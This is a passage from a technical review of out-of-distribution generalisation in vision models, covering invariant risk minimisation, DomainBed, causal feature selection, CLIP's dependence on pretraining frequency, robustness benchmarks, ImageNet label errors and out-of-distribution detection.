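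In *Beyond the Training Cameras*, Ding (2026) studied the direction from which a camera views a red and a blue sphere. As the camera moved, a program adjusted its zoom and aim to keep the centres of the spheres at the same two pixels. A network therefore had to infer the direction from perspective, shading and shadows. Ding trained linear probes on the frozen features of eight pretrained models and tested the probes on new scenes. Some test cameras were near the training positions, while others were farther away, with a gap to the nearest training position of at least half the distance between the spheres.

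For comparison, Ding trained a small network on measurements of the spheres and their shadows, such as their areas. Near the training cameras, the network's average error was 2.4 degrees, and the probes' errors ranged from 2.1 to 6.5. Farther away, the network's error rose to 63 degrees (random guessing would give 90), while seven of the eight probes stayed between 6 and 9 degrees and the eighth had an error of 22. Testing only near the training cameras would not have revealed this difference.

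The probes' success shows less generalisation than it may seem to. The camera positions were new to the probes, but the models may have seen similar views in pretraining. The training cameras also reached the far side of the spheres, though only at short range. Many of the distant test views therefore combined a familiar direction with an unfamiliar distance or height, which is closer to a new combination of values than to a new value.

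Changing the objects also weakened the result. When Ding replaced the spheres with cylinders, the probes on both models tested in detail failed at the distant positions. Among the training cameras, the visible top of a cylinder indicates the viewing direction, but it also changes with the camera's height. With scanned household objects, two of the models had errors above 90 degrees at the distant positions. Even probes trained and tested on a single pair of objects did not generalise to distant cameras.

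### What rendered factors leave out

In a rendered dataset, the experimenter can vary each factor independently, but in natural scenes, factors often affect each other through shadows, reflections and overlapping objects. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) reports that networks have particular trouble with such interactions, citing a 2024 finding by Montero and colleagues that even highly disentangled networks can fail on new combinations when factors interact.

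Results on clean pictures may therefore overstate how well networks generalise in natural scenes. They could also understate it, because training on only three digits in two colours each does little to make a network separate digit from colour, whereas photographs vary in thousands of ways at once. The tests on CLIP and DINOv2 address this only partly, because their test pictures were still simple and mostly synthetic.

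It is also unclear how much coverage a natural scene would require. Uselis and colleagues varied two factors at a time, so their experiments don't establish whether the training data must include most pairings of values or most complete combinations. With ten factors of ten values each, there are 4,500 pairings (45 pairs of factors with 100 combinations each), and a training set could include most of them. There are ten billion complete combinations, and no dataset could include three quarters of those.

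## Trials of training methods meant to keep only stable features

No dataset can cover most combinations of causes in natural scenes, so some researchers have tried changing the training procedure to make networks ignore spurious features. Such a procedure needs a way to recognise which features are spurious.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that must distinguish cows from camels. In photographs from one country, 80% of the cows might stand in green pastures, and in photographs from another, 90%. The link between grass and cows differs between the countries, but a cow's shape indicates a cow in both. Engineers usually pool and shuffle their data before training, which discards the evidence of this difference.

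The approach assumes that causal mechanisms stay the same when other conditions change. The link between a bark's acoustic features and the label "bark" should therefore hold in every kennel, while the link between the recorder's hum and the label may not. A stable link is evidence, but not proof, that a feature reflects the cause, since two kennels might use recorders with the same hum. These methods rely on differences between environments, as the theorems on latent variables did, but they aim only to predict the label reliably.

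### Invariant risk minimisation step by step

Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, adjusts a network to reduce its average loss on the pooled training data. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, adds a condition. It splits the network into a representation Φ and a classifier w that turns the representation into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, the aim is to

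minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

If Φ includes the grass, the best classifier w for the second country relies on grass more than the best w for the first, so no single w is best in both. A single w can be best in both countries if Φ includes only the animal's shape.

Checking this condition exactly would require finding the best classifier for each environment again and again during training. The practical version avoids this by having Φ output a single score for each picture and fixing the classifier at w = 1, so that it merely multiplies the score by one. Arjovsky and colleagues call it a dummy classifier. Training then minimises

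Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The derivative in the second measures whether making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in environment e. If it would, w = 1 is not the best classifier there, and the second term adds a penalty. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The penalty alone would be useless, because it is zero for a network that gives every picture a score of zero.

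### The coloured-digits test

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so shape predicted the label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that colour predicted the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

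In training, a rule based on colour is right 85% of the time (the average of 90% and 80%), compared with 75% for the shape rule. Using both features doesn't raise accuracy above 85%, because colour is more likely to be right whenever the two disagree. In the test environment, the colour rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while the shape rule's stays at 75%.

The penalty changes which rule wins. Suppose the network gives a score of s to the colour that usually accompanies label 1 and −s to the other, and converts s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). In an environment where colour is right a fraction q of the time, the derivative at w = 1 is

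s × (p − q).

The derivative is zero only if the network's confidence p equals its accuracy q. When q is 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, no single value of p makes both derivatives zero. With p = 0.85, s is about 1.73 and the derivatives are −0.087 and +0.087, so their squares add up to 0.015. For shape, q is 0.75 in both environments, so p = 0.75 makes the penalty zero.

The colour score still has the lower loss over the two environments, at 0.85 compared with 1.12 for the shape score. The shape score is better overall only if λ is above about 19.

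| Training method | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible use of shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six points of the network that never saw colour. An engineer who knew that colour was the shortcut could remove it, as in the third row, so IRM is more useful when nobody knows what the shortcut is. The test also suits IRM unusually well, because the shortcut differs in strength between the training environments and then reverses in the test data.

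### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) divides the training data into groups and minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. In practice, training gives more weight to the groups on which the network does badly.

The result depends on how engineers choose the groups. If the groups are the two training environments, the colour rule's worst accuracy is 80%, which beats the shape rule's 75%. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the solution to worst-environment training is also a candidate solution to ordinary training with the environments reweighted. Reweighting doesn't help if the shortcut improves accuracy in every environment.

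If the engineer instead forms four groups, one for each pairing of label and colour, the colour rule gets every picture wrong in two of them. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in all four, so worst-group training now favours shape. But somebody has to know that colour is the shortcut and record the colour of each picture. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that group DRO typically needs such group labels.

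### How many environments a method needs

Two environments were enough for the coloured digits because they had only one spurious feature. Suppose each picture also has a thick or thin border. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, while the border predicts it 80% of the time in the first and 90% in the second. Given the label, colour and border are independent.

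A network could now use a score that counts how many of the two features point to label 1. In both environments, the features agree in 74% of the pictures, and when they agree they are right 97% of the time. When they disagree, the two labels are equally likely. The score therefore has a stable link to the label, and IRM's penalty can be zero. Following the features when they agree and guessing when they disagree gives 85% accuracy, which is higher than shape gives. But if each feature were right only 10% of the time in a new environment, accuracy would fall to 10%. A third training environment in which each feature is right 80% of the time would show that the score's link to the label is not stable, because the features would be right only 94% of the time when they agree.

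Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. It requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, where d is the number of input values and r is the number of independent quantities that the representation keeps. With ten inputs, a representation that keeps five quantities needs more than seven environments, and one that keeps a single quantity needs more than 19. They call the result pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments. They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear networks.

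### The DomainBed comparison

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ordinary training with IRM, group DRO and six other methods. Both researchers had worked on IRM. Their test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several environments. They withheld one environment at a time, trained on the others, and tried 20 random choices of settings for each method. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

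With settings chosen by accuracy on held-back pictures from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy in the withheld environments, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the features' means and covariances similar across environments, reached 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports the same order for the first three methods on five of the datasets, with 63.3% for ordinary training, 61.6% for IRM and 60.9% for group DRO, but warns that averages alone can be misleading.

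Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did well because they used a larger network, tuned it carefully and randomly altered the training pictures. They describe such alterations as removing features. Randomly changing the colours, for instance, makes the network rely less on colour. This has a similar effect to IRM, except that an engineer decides what to remove.

On the coloured digits, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%. These figures average over all three environments, each withheld in turn, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% above. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using pictures from the withheld environment, the scores rose to 58.5% and 70.2%. IRM could find better networks, but choosing settings by accuracy in the training environments missed them. When the withheld environment is the reversed one, a colour rule scores 85% on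 held-back training pictures and a shape rule 75%, so choosing by training-environment accuracy favours networks that rely on colour. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the same explanation for the low scores of many methods in DomainBed.

Another way to choose settings is to hold out one training environment and test on it. With the coloured digits, this leaves only one environment for training, so IRM has no other environment to compare it with. Under this method, IRM scored 36.3% and ordinary training scored 34.2%.

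The comparison is less informative about the other six datasets than it appears from the averages. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the environments in these datasets change how the images look, for example from photographs to cartoons, but probably not how an image relates to its label. IRM was designed for shortcuts whose strength varies between environments, which may not be the main difficulty here.

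### Recent trials, including pretrained models

The general assessment has changed little since 2020. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, still describe ordinary training as frequently better than these methods on realistic benchmarks, though they cite earlier comparisons rather than new ones. They say this is because the available environments usually don't determine which features are stable, and because even when they do, the stable features may predict the label only weakly.

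Newer methods often use more information than IRM. Kim and colleagues assume engineers have unlabelled data from the new environment. Their method trains against the worst plausible mixture of the rules learned from different sources. They report large gains on datasets with built-in spurious features, including coloured digits.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, start from the pretrained model CLIP. They divide each caption into words that name the class and words that describe the context, and treat the context as the environment. They then add a training stage meant to make the model rely on features that are stable across contexts, and report that this improves out-of-distribution performance.

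Both results come from the methods' developers, and such reports call for caution because in DomainBed, well-tuned ordinary training beat every earlier published result that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared it with. As in the earlier experiments with CLIP, the pretraining data may also have included the new conditions.

### Causal features in tables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models that use only causes of the label do better in new environments. Their 16 tasks used tables rather than sensor data, so each column had a known meaning, such as age or education.

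In one task, the models predicted diabetes, and the environments were groups of people of different races. Nastl and Hardt classed education, sex, marital status and former smoking as causes, and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity and current smoking as arguable causes, because diabetes may also affect them.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate in the new environments, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, the models that used only causes often did little more than predict the most common label. Five tasks had columns that were clearly effects of the label, and adding these to the causes improved accuracy in new environments in all five.

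On the eight tasks with enough environments, Nastl and Hardt also tested IRM and four other causal methods, some of them developed after *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) identified major failure cases. None of the five did better than standard models trained on the arguable causes.

Some lists of causes were very short. The list for deaths in hospital had five of the table's 7,491 columns, so a weak result is unsurprising. But the list of arguable causes had 1,445 columns and did not beat the full table either. Removing any one column from the lists of causes, or choosing columns at random, did not change the overall conclusion, apart from an odd result in one task about students' answers.

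Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the tables did not meet the conditions of the causal theory. In the three tasks they examined, where the full table had a particularly large advantage, the links between several supposed causes and the label changed a great deal between environments, while many other columns had stable links to the label. Either some columns were in the wrong class or the tables left out a common cause of a column and the label. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, but claim that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables of this type.

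Even a correct list of causes may not be the best choice. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, construct an example with two training environments and one new one:

| Features used | Error in training environment 1 | Error in training environment 2 | Error in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and an unstable feature | 1% | 4% | 49% |
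| Causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A stable effect of the label | 3% | 5% | 4% |

This matters more for perception than for tabular data, because sensor data are mostly effects of the source. A bark is an effect of a dog, so a detector limited to the causes of dogs would have almost nothing to use. It needs effects that dogs produce in the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt's results therefore don't carry over directly to images or sound, and they themselves mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals.

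### When such methods help

Dropping an unstable feature helps only if its link to the label changes enough. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which the label is y = ax + s(b·r) + noise. Here x is a causal feature, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is the strength of their link to y. After training with s = 1, the model using all features did better than the model using only x when s stayed at 1, but worse when s became −1.

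For example, suppose a = 1 and r is a single feature with b = 1. If x, r and the noise are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the full model learns to predict x + r and the causal model learns to predict x. In a new environment where the link has strength s, their mean squared errors are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s². The full model is therefore better as long as the link keeps more than half its strength. Similarly, in the coloured-digits test, the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule in any environment where colour predicts the label more than 75% of the time.

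Where the labels come from also matters. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that when people label photographs by looking at them, the relation between pixels and labels is often much the same everywhere, so ordinary training has a good chance of success. They expect invariance to be more useful when the label comes from another source, as when a network must predict a biopsy result from an X-ray.

A few labelled examples from the new environment can help engineers choose which features a model should use. Kostin and colleagues give the example of predicting skin cancer in a population with a different range of skin tones. A doctor may know that one symptom looks different in the new population but be unsure about another. Engineers can train one model on the cancer's causes alone and a second that adds the uncertain symptom, then use a small labelled sample from the new population to decide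 between them.

For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled patients needed to choose between the two models is inversely proportional to the difference between the models' errors in the new population. Halving the difference doubles the number needed, and with far fewer patients, no method can choose reliably. Large shifts tend to increase the difference and make the choice easier. The proof assumes that someone can list the candidate sets of features, which is feasible for symptoms in a table but much harder for pixels.

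## Benchmark tests of large pretrained vision models

The usual alternative to a special training method is to train on more, and more varied, pictures. Engineers take this furthest with foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data, such as captioned pictures from much of the web, and then reused for many tasks. These models recognise objects under far more conditions than earlier networks could, but they train on so much data that it is hard to tell which test pictures are new to them.

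### Tests built on ImageNet

ImageNet-1k has long been the standard test of image recognition. A network has to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, such as goldfish or pier. Photographers tend to centre an object, show its familiar side and take the picture where the object usually belongs, and a network can learn these habits along with the objects. In 2019, researchers released three test sets that use ImageNet classes but different pictures:

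- ImageNetV2 has 10,000 new photographs, collected in nearly the same way as the originals. It mostly tests new members of known kinds.
- ObjectNet has photographs of household objects at unusual angles and in unusual places, so it tests new combinations of object, viewpoint and background.
- ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 drawings, which lack the colours and most of the textures of photographs.

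Networks trained on ImageNet lost accuracy on all three test sets, even on ImageNetV2. The losses were fairly predictable, though. When researchers plotted each network's accuracy on ImageNet against its accuracy on a new test set, the points lay close to a line.

Effective robustness measures how far a model lies above this line:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy.

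Suppose ordinary networks with 70% accuracy on ImageNet score 45% on a set of drawings, and those with 80% score 57%. If the relationship is linear, each extra point on ImageNet adds 1.2 points on the drawings, so a model with 76% on ImageNet should score 45 + 6 × 1.2 = 52.2%. If it scores 65%, its effective robustness is the difference, 12.8 points. An ordinary network with 85% on ImageNet and 63% on the drawings has an effective robustness of zero, because its predicted score is also 63%. In practice, researchers often rescale the accuracies before they fit the line, since no accuracy can exceed 100%.

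CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lay far above the line on drawings and on ObjectNet. It was trained on pictures paired with captions, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a goldfish", one for each class. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from ImageNet.

CLIP's advantage has two possible explanations. Its representation of a goldfish may be more general than those of earlier networks, or its training data may have included many drawings of goldfish. Drawings are out-of-distribution for a network trained on ImageNet photographs, but they are common on the web, where CLIP's training images came from. Effective robustness can't distinguish between the two explanations because it is calculated only from test accuracies.

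### Similar pictures and concept frequency

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested whether CLIP's accuracy depends on having trained on pictures like those in the test sets. They removed similar pictures from the training data until the rest were no closer to the test pictures than ImageNet's training photographs are. CLIP models trained on the remaining pictures were less accurate on some test sets, but their accuracy stayed high overall. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), they removed whole styles instead. Models trained only on natural photographs did considerably worse on drawings and similar pictures, so a good part of CLIP's advantage on those pictures came from having seen their styles in training.

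In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) took 4,029 concepts, mostly types of object, from existing tests and counted the pictures of each in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned pictures. They counted a picture only if its caption mentioned the concept and an automatic tagger also found it in the image. They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators.

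CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training pictures showing that concept. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures adds ten points of accuracy, adding another ten points takes 10,000 pictures in total, and ten more takes 100,000. The trend also appeared in a model trained entirely on artificial pictures.

Models might do well on frequent concepts only because their training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to their test sets from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy across their tests fell sharply but was still higher for more frequent concepts. They conclude that "zero-shot" is a misleading name, because much of the models' success comes from concepts that appeared often in training.

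This evidence bears more on whether models generalise to new kinds of thing than on whether they generalise to new members of a familiar kind. A CLIP model that recognises a new photograph of a goldfish has generalised to a new goldfish, even if it first needed thousands of other goldfish pictures. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise for reasons other than rarity, since the tests include bird species and aircraft types, which are hard to tell apart however many pictures there are.

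### New combinations of familiar objects

*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tests how CLIP handles combinations of objects that were missing from its training data. It uses a list of 945 objects, which gives about 446,000 pairs. CLIP would need far more data if it had to see many examples of every combination rather than of each object.

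Researchers tested CLIP models on two standard sets of captioned photographs. For each model, they kept the examples whose objects had each appeared in that model's training data but never all together. In the main test, the model ranked the photographs by how well they matched a caption, and it succeeded if the right one was in its top ten. CLIP did about as well on new combinations of objects as on familiar ones. When it had to find the caption for a photograph, accuracy fell somewhat more for new combinations but remained high.

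The number of training pictures of each object predicted success. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these numbers with a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

CLIP found the right photograph more often when the geometric mean of the number of training pictures for each of the two objects was higher, even if the objects had never appeared together in training. An object with 100 training pictures and one with 10,000 have a geometric mean of 1,000, the same as two objects with 1,000 each.

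The result supports the idea that CLIP learns each object class separately. In training pictures, certain objects often appear together, such as dogs with leads or sofas. If CLIP had learned only "dog with lead" and "dog on sofa", the number of dog pictures would be a poor predictor of how well it recognises a dog beside a piano. The separate counts can predict success because what CLIP learned about dogs in other combinations carries over. The geometric mean is consistent with this, since the chance of recognising two objects independently is the product of the chances for each. The result also agrees with the controlled experiments in which CLIP's features were partly additive.

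These tests may overstate how well CLIP generalises to new combinations of objects. Captions often leave out things in the background, so CLIP may have seen many dogs beside pianos that the count missed. In the test that started from photographs, 89–98% of examples counted as new combinations, compared with 17–44% in the test that started from captions. Wiedemer and colleagues attribute the difference to background objects. A group of three objects also counted as new even if every pair in it had appeared before. If only a few photographs contain a piano, a model can rank the right photograph of a dog beside a piano in its top ten without recognising the dog.

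Recognising each object separately is also not enough for some scenes. To distinguish a red cup on a blue plate from a blue cup on a red plate, a model has to connect each colour with the right object. Wiedemer and colleagues tested only combinations of objects, and they expect success to be harder to predict on tasks that require connecting properties with objects.

### Objects that other models find difficult

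Newer tests mostly concern vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Outsiders often can't search these models' training data, so Lin and colleagues built OODBench by using two other models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to identify unusual examples. An object in a photograph counts as out-of-distribution for either of these two models if the model rates the object's name as a poor match for the picture, or rates the name of something else as a better match. In practice, these objects have little to do with the main scene or have an odd form.

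The test contains about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about everyday and street scenes. For each object, the model answers both "Does this image contain a [class]?" and the same question with "not" added, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

| Model | Ordinary examples | One scoring model flags the object | Both flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
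| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised Gemini's accuracy from 63.5% to 73.5% on the objects that both scoring models flagged, but it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary examples from 92.0% to 78.1%.

The drops are large, but novelty may not be the cause. CLIP and BLIP-2 give low scores to small or half-hidden objects, which are difficult even for a model that saw thousands of them in training. Lin and colleagues argue that the examples are new. They estimate that, for 49 of 50 open models, at most 5% of comparable image–text pairs had a match in the training data. But even without a match, the object could have appeared in training pictures whose captions didn't mention it. The safest conclusion is that several vision-language models have trouble with the same objects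 as CLIP and BLIP-2.

### Altered pictures

Changing the recording channel can also make test pictures unfamiliar. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 types of alteration to the pictures in two existing tests. They used 42 types at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, for a total of 133 altered versions. They tested 11 open-weight models, including recent ones such as Qwen3-VL, and based their main comparison on nine.

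How bad a picture looked to people poorly predicted how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, a test that depends heavily on the picture, strong darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild frosted-glass effect lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from changes such as resampling the picture to a larger size or bending it elastically. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of mild alterations lowered accuracy by no more than one point.

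Saxena and colleagues also ran each test without pictures. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 90.2% of the MMBench questions correctly with the original pictures and 42.0% with none, a difference of 48.2 points. The most harmful alteration lowered its score by 30.2 points, about 63% of that difference. The other test, MMMU-Pro, is much less sensitive to failures of perception, because pictures raised scores on it by only 7 to 17 points.

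Turning the picture upside down lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 alterations did at full strength. Inverting the colours lowered MMBench scores by about ten points. Some of these losses may be legitimate, because both changes can alter the right answer to a question about position or colour. That objection doesn't apply to resampling or blur, which leave the scene unchanged.

### Spurious features in everyday questions

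Unlike the previous two tests, the one in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) isolates spurious features. It starts from mistakes made by a strong model, GPT-4o, which got 11,225 of 55,911 questions about pictures wrong. With GPT-4o's help, human annotators found 194 cases in which a spurious feature seemed to be responsible. In one example, a model might take an umbrella as a sign of rain although the sun is shining.

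To test each suspected feature, Yang and colleagues used an image generator to make ten pictures with the feature and ten without it, all with the same right answer. They kept 124 cases in which the feature reduced the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

All 15 vision-language models did worse than random guessing on the original photographs, with the best scoring 37.9% compared with 40.7% for guessing. This test is harsh because the photographs were chosen for having fooled GPT-4o, and other models may share its weaknesses. The artificial pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on those with the spurious feature and 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources.

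Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two smaller models, training them further on a small set of examples with some of the 124 spurious features. They tested the models on others of the 124.

| Examples used for fine-tuning | Photographs with an unseen spurious feature: Llama | The same: Qwen | Ordinary questions: Llama | The same: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
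| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Artificial pictures with spurious features | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| A mixture of the two | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

Accuracy on unseen spurious features roughly doubled, although the models had no information about which features were unreliable. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene. Another explanation is that they learned to reject the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every spurious example. A model that did this would do well on new examples of the same type but badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The losses in the last two columns fit this explanation. A test that also showed umbrellas in the rain could help distinguish the two explanations.

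### Label errors and more recent models

These figures depend on the accuracy of the test labels. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's standard test set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (August 2026). About 12% of the official labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of photographs that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the photographs showed objects from several classes, although ImageNet accepts only one answer for each.

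The study also reports results for GPT-5.4, a frontier model but no longer OpenAI's latest. Its accuracy was 72.5% with the official labels and 77.6% with the corrected ones, under which naming any object in the photograph counts as correct. The accuracy of EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, rose only from 91.3% to 91.4%.

EVA-02's score against ImageNet's official labels is suspiciously high. Of the 48,114 photographs that show a valid class, 4,150 have a wrong official label, so a perfect classifier could match at most 91.4% of the official labels. EVA-02 scored within 0.1 percentage points of this limit even though it made mistakes on correctly labelled photographs. The reported accuracies imply that it gave the official answer on at least 1,370 of the photographs where that answer is wrong. With 1,000 classes to choose from, this is very unlikely to be chance. EVA-02 has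 probably learned some of the systematic errors in ImageNet's labels, such as confusing two similar species of snake. The figures for GPT-5.4 don't imply that it agrees with the wrong labels in this way.

Volkov and colleagues also marked objects that appear only as toys, drawings or other imitations. On photographs with a single label, GPT-5.4 scored 77.9% overall and 75.6% on imitations, a difference that could be chance because there were only 410 imitations. EfficientNetV2, an older type of network trained on ImageNet, fell from 88.8% to 79.0%, which is too large a drop to be explained by chance. GPT-5.4 therefore seems less sensitive to the change of style, although it was still less accurate than EfficientNetV2 on imitations.

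The label errors also affect the test sets built on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues looked at pictures on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2 gave the same answer. Judged by the corrected labels, this shared answer was wrong for 4.7% of the ImageNet photographs. On ImageNet-Sketch, it disagreed with the official label for 13.4% of 33,120 drawings. If the two models are as reliable on drawings as on photographs, the difference of 8.6 points means that at least 2,861 drawings have wrong labels. The same calculation gives a minimum of 436 wrongly labelled pictures each for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

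However, ImageNet-Sketch is meant to test whether models are as reliable on drawings as on photographs. If both models make the same mistakes more often on drawings, some of the supposed label errors are really model errors. The estimate can't separate label errors from model errors unless people check the drawings. The distinction matters for effective robustness because extra label errors in a new test set lower even a perfect model's accuracy on it.

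### Benchmarks on which both accuracies rise

Even with correct labels, a benchmark can fail to test whether a model relies on spurious features. On many benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that such benchmarks can't show that spurious features do little harm in practice, because their new environments don't change those features in a way that would hurt a model that relies on them.

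Suppose one network recognises cows by shape alone, another uses both shape and grass, and both are tested on two sets of new photographs. In the first set, cows still mostly stand on grass. The second set has cows on beaches and camels in meadows.

| Network | In-distribution | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shape and grass | 90% | 86% | 40% |

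On the first test set, the network that uses grass has the higher accuracy both in and out of distribution. Anyone who tested only on that set would choose this network and see no sign of the shortcut. On the second set, it has the lower accuracy. The argument also helps explain why ordinary training did so well in DomainBed, where most environments changed only how pictures looked.

A single benchmark can contain both types of picture. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used test sets for groups of pictures on which the usual pattern breaks down. They found such groups, which an average over the whole test set hides, and the pictures in them shared a meaningful theme. A search through enough subsets would turn up some exceptions by chance, so the shared themes are important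 evidence that these failures are real.

CLIP can have high effective robustness on drawings or new viewpoints and still rely heavily on backgrounds. The measure compares CLIP with other networks on the same pictures, so it reveals a shortcut only if those pictures make the shortcut fail. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the common assumption that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in use.

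### Recognising an unknown kind

All of these tests assume that the right answer is among the model's classes or options. For an input of an unknown kind, such as the fox outside the kennel fence, a system may have no right answer and should flag the input instead. Many methods try to do this with a classifier trained only on the known kinds. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most of these methods measure something other than whether an input is of an unknown kind.

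One group of methods uses the classifier's confidence. Suppose a network that distinguishes cats from dogs gives a picture a score of 4 for "dog" and 0 for "cat". It converts these scores into a probability of e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or about 98%, for "dog". A picture of an aeroplane can receive the same scores if it shares the features that separate dogs from cats. The probability only compares "dog" with "cat", so it can be high even when the picture shows neither.

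Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They set the threshold so that each network accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs as familiar. On average, the networks also accepted more than 60% of pictures from other sources. Networks sometimes reject familiar pictures too. For example, a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a mouse can produce low confidence because both labels are right.

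A second group of methods measures how far a picture's internal features lie from those of the training pictures. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For a picture with features h and a class c with average features μ, its square is

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ),

where Σ records how much the features of known pictures vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in a direction where known pictures vary little. The method flags the picture if it is far from every class.

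The distance measure fails when the network never learned the features that make the unknown kind different. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it dogs. The distance ranked a random dog as less familiar than a random picture of a known kind only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The training had not required the network to learn what separates dogs from cats. Fodor pointed out the same gap in Dretske's learning period, which included no foxes.

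Larger models reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best possible result, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown pictures, although a real detector could never be trained on the unknown ones. Even with features from DINOv2, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect score on difficult cases. They call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. Actual detectors did clearly worse than the linear classifier, partly because there was no way to tell in advance which features would matter. The best features for detecting one set of unknown pictures were often poor for another.

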